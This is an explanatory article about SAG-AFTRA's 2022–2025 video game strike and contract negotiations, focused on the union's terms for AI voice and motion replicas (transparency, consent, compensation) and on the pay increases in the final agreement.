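The talks that began in October 2022 covered wages and safety as well as AI. When members authorized a strike in September 2023, the two sides had tentatively agreed on more than half of the proposals but still disagreed on pay, Kotaku reported. In March 2024 Elmaleh told GamesBeat that AI was the last issue left and that the talks were "at a standstill".

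The 2017 contract had no AI terms, according to ABC News' *Hollywood's video game actors want to avoid a strike*, so the committee had little to build on within games. But it could draw on the union's work in film and television, where Zeke Alton, a committee member who had studied the technology closely, had helped with the AI proposals.

### Rules for an absent actor

Elmaleh summed up the union's proposal as "transparency, consent, and compensation". Transparency comes first, because performers who don't know what a company plans to do with a replica can't meaningfully consent to it. Compensation follows from the idea that a performance keeps its value when a company uses it to make something new.

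She worried that companies would bury permission for AI in a rider, an addition to a performer's contract that is easy to miss or misread. Software could then make actors say things they had never said and perhaps never would. A replica can't object to such a line as an actor in the booth can. Elmaleh told GamesBeat that the union was trying, through its terms, to recapture that conversation and make it an obligation.

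GamesBeat asked how any contract could keep up with AI. Elmaleh said she cared less about tools and terminology than about "the verb of creating material that derives from an actor without the actor present". She argued that a studio that does this owes the actor information, a choice and payment, whatever software it uses. She hoped this rule would last, but expected the payment terms to need the most revision.

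Elmaleh also wanted to protect actors from companies that had never hired them. In *SAG-AFTRA: We want to exhaust every option*, a mid-2024 GamesIndustry.biz interview, the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, brought up Scarlett Johansson, who had declined to voice ChatGPT and later accused OpenAI of imitating her. OpenAI denied it. Elmaleh said the case pointed to a less discussed risk, and she wanted the contract to apply when a company prompts a generative system with a performer's name, or with a character the performer is known for, and gets a recognizable imitation.

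She told ABC News that actors feared their work would become "grist for the mill that displaces us". But she thought that if a company met all three conditions, a replica could be more like a "prosthetic extension", an extra arm that does additional work while the value still goes to the actor. She was trying out the comparison and said it might need to evolve.

Elmaleh also argued that no particular use of AI was inevitable. She told Kotaku that people could still decide what fair work looks like, and that unions exist for that purpose. This was not a call to keep AI out of games. Crabtree-Ireland said in the Los Angeles Times' *Striking video game actors hit picket lines over AI* that he sympathized with members who wanted no AI but that the union could not achieve that.

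Elmaleh was personally more cautious about AI than the position she negotiated for. In Aftermath's *As Video Game Industry Goes All-In On AI* (2024), she said she was "a little bit more on the conservative side" about having a replica of her voice because she loved collaborating. Two months later she told GamesBeat that she was "more allergic to this tech than some other folks" on the committee. By then, talks with AI companies that had approached the union respectfully had cleared up many of her concerns. She would decide case by case, depending on whether she trusted the developer. She cited a National Association of Voice Actors survey in which respondents split almost evenly on whether they were open to the technology. As chair, she wanted terms that would work for both groups.

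### The Replica deal and other objections

In January 2024 SAG-AFTRA announced an agreement with Replica Studios, an AI voice company, that let union actors license replicas of their voices for games. Some of the sharpest criticism came from the union's own members. Many first learned of the agreement from the announcement, and some were furious.

Elmaleh blamed this on poor communication. Members saw AI as a possible threat to their careers, so a surprise deal alarmed them. The union then released the full agreement and offered to answer questions, and she stressed that the committee members who had deliberated on it worked in games themselves. She was reassured that the controversy stopped growing. That is weak evidence that the terms were good, since anger often fades for other reasons. The opt-out is a better argument for them, because actors could refuse to let Replica's customers keep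 using their voices in new works.

GamesBeat also suggested that AI could spare actors from recording a hundred versions of a scream. Elmaleh agreed that this might help. Some actors had told her they would like a "digital stunt double" for vocally stressful work, and it could open up roles they now avoid. She enjoys recording screams and other efforts herself, but she didn't think her preference should decide the matter for everyone.

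She was more skeptical of arguments about cost. She had questioned whether actors were too expensive for small studios, and she also doubted that those studios would need AI to make their games. Her doubts about cost don't fully address studios whose problem is the amount of dialogue.

Embark Studios has made that argument about *Arc Raiders*, an online shooter that uses text-to-speech software trained on actors' recordings. In November 2026, the developers said it was "too impractical to record" every line, according to PC Gamer's *'There was some really fair criticism'*. Audio director Bence Pajor said actors "would just go crazy" if they had to read them all. Embark has since re-recorded some lines with people.

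In GamesRadar+'s *Arc Raiders had to use AI voices, dev insists*, Diana Gardner, who plays Celeste in the game, called the technology "freeing" because she can take other jobs and come back for short sessions. This is close to Elmaleh's extra arm. But Gardner already has a part, and GamesRadar+ pointed out that professional actors could have played the game's minor characters. Consent and payment do much less for an actor who never gets hired than for one whose voice a studio copies. Scott Lambright, who has voiced monsters and background characters, told ABC News that small roles like these give actors the confidence to take on bigger ones.

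### Who counts as a performer?

Audrey Cooling, a spokesperson for the companies, told the Los Angeles Times that the union had walked away "when we are so close to a deal". In TheWrap's *Video Games on Strike*, a spokesperson said the companies' latest proposal offered "meaningful AI protections", including a consent requirement.

The union accepted part of this. Crabtree-Ireland told GamesIndustry.biz that the companies had agreed to "many, if not all" of the protections, but that some refused to extend them to every member. SAG-AFTRA said the protections would cover voice actors but not stunt and motion capture performers. When the strike began, Fortune (2024) reported that the committee said the main issue was how the companies defined a "performer".

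Elmaleh argued that movement is acting too. She told LAist that motion capture performers run, slip and fall as a particular soldier, civilian or monster, and that making each one believable is "obviously performance". She told TheWrap that motion capture was especially vulnerable because a company could copy the movements from one project and use them in other games without the performer knowing.

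She later overstated how little the companies had offered. She said in the May 2025 issue of Edge that they "basically didn't address our AI proposal" until the strike, but she had told GamesIndustry.biz before the strike that the union had gained "some partial coverage".

### The strike

At a press conference when the strike began in July 2024, Elmaleh said the union's demands were fair and feasible and that "anything less is exploitation", according to SAG-AFTRA's magazine.

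TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Suspends Video Game Strike After 320 Days* reported that games already in early development before August 2023 were exempt from the strike, including *Grand Theft Auto VI* and *Fortnite*, on which Elmaleh directs voices. The strike led Bungie to release an episode of *Destiny 2* with voice lines missing, and Hideo Kojima said it would delay two of his studio's games.

Companies could keep hiring union actors for struck games if they signed an interim agreement with the AI terms the union wanted. By June 2025, 49 companies had signed for more than 120 games, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025). Elmaleh said that many employers were "more than willing" to provide the protections. The signings support her claim that the terms were feasible, although a company with no plans to use replicas gave up little by signing.

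She also accused some companies of using misleading casting notices to attract performers during the strike. In early 2025 she and Crabtree-Ireland wrote in a letter to members, which SAG-AFTRA published, that the companies' latest AI proposal had "alarming loopholes". They said it would let companies use past performances without the new protections and keep using replicas during a future strike.

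Another dispute arose in May 2025, when *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader who talked with players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones had died the previous year, and his family had agreed to the use of his voice. SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labor practice charge against Llama Productions, the company that employed *Fortnite*'s performers, alleging that it had replaced performers' work without bargaining over the change. Elmaleh had made a similar argument in January 2024, when she told Aftermath that employers must bargain with the union over AI. She said she had first heard of Microsoft's partnership with Inworld, a company that makes AI-driven game characters, when Microsoft announced it.

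The companies had by then made what they called their "last, best and final offer", but on May 14 they sent a counterproposal on the remaining issues. That counterproposal led to the tentative agreement in June. The union then suspended the strike, and members ratified the contract in July. After the vote, Elmaleh told Reuters, in a report carried by Allwork.Space (2025), that AI had been "the centerpiece of our proposal package".

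### What the contract secures

The new contract is more complicated than the single rule Elmaleh had described to GamesBeat. A studio's obligations depend partly on where it got the material for a replica and partly on how it uses the replica.

**Transparency.** Before using a replica, a company must give the performer a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025) lists details such as the game's genre, the size of the role and whether the content is sexual or violent. The company must also disclose any "real-time generation", in which the replica produces new speech while someone is playing.

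According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the company has to report within 90 days of a game's release which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay. Elmaleh and Crabtree-Ireland had complained in their letter that companies refused to provide this kind of information. But the reports come from the employers, and performers have few ways to check them. Crabtree-Ireland told GamesIndustry.biz that the talks did not deal with the data companies use to train AI models. Elmaleh thought this data deserved scrutiny but left the question mainly to legislation and the courts.

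Performers must consent in writing to the use of a replica, separately from accepting the job. When hiring a performer, a company usually can't ask for permission to use a replica in future games, but it can for a named franchise if it describes the planned use. Consent lapses if the use no longer matches the description, and a strike suspends it. However, performers cannot withdraw a replica that is already generating speech in a game.

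A performer's consent remains valid after death unless the performer limited it. If the performer gave no consent, the company must ask the performer's representative or the union. Elmaleh had told GamesBeat she thought the union's proposal included estates.

Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) describes several exceptions to the consent rules. A studio does not need consent to use a replica in pre-production work on a franchise that already employs the performer. Parody and some other forms of protected speech are exempt when the replica comes from outside the union's game contracts.

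The largest gap is the requirement that an AI performance be "objectively identifiable" as the performer. SAG-AFTRA (2025) explained that in March 2025 the union had accepted some test of recognizability, but wanted to use employment contracts and other business records to establish whose performance it was. The union gave up that standard by May. Davis+Gilbert's lawyers concluded that an AI performance nobody can identify appears to be exempt, and that the two sides may argue over what counts as identifiable. Actors who disguise their voices well could therefore have the weakest protection.

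The rules on prompting AI with a performer's name protect only performers who have worked under a SAG-AFTRA contract in the past three years. They do not mention prompts that use a character's name, though Elmaleh had wanted to include them.

Movement performers gained less than she had sought. The rules on visual replicas apply to scripted cinematic scenes, so a company seems not to need consent to generate, for example, a soldier falling over during ordinary play. Under the drafts from May 2025, a company that used captured movement in another game, including to generate new material, would instead make a one-time payment of at least 125% of scale per session, according to SAG-AFTRA's comparison chart.

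**Compensation.** A performer earns one session fee for every 300 lines that a vocal replica generates. A line averages ten words, and a scream or grunt also counts as a line. A studio that used a replica to give the city guard 900 new lines would owe the actor three session fees.

The companies had also wanted the option of paying a flat rate of at least six times scale to generate unlimited material with a replica for three years. At the rate of one fee per 300 lines, the minimum flat rate would have saved them money on any part with more than 1,800 generated lines. The union objected that this would undercut performers with large roles, and the companies dropped the proposal.

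There is no minimum payment for most replicas made from outside material or by prompting with a name. The performer has to negotiate a price, which is easier for a star than for someone who needs the job. The law firm Davis+Gilbert expects more producers to consider AI as a result.

### The pay rise

The contract raised minimum pay by 15.17% on ratification and by a further 3% each November from 2025 to 2027. The increases compound, so a $1,000 fee grows as follows:

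| Date | Increase | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 15.17% | $1,151.70 |
| November 2025 | 3% | $1,186.25 |
| November 2026 | 3% | $1,221.84 |
| November 2027 | 3% | $1,258.49 |

GamesBeat reported that the companies called these increases "historic". The increases were better than the companies' 2023 position, which would have raised the same fee to about $1,125 in the contract's third year. The union's 2023 demand would have raised it to about $1,201 by late 2024, a level that performers did not reach until November 2026.
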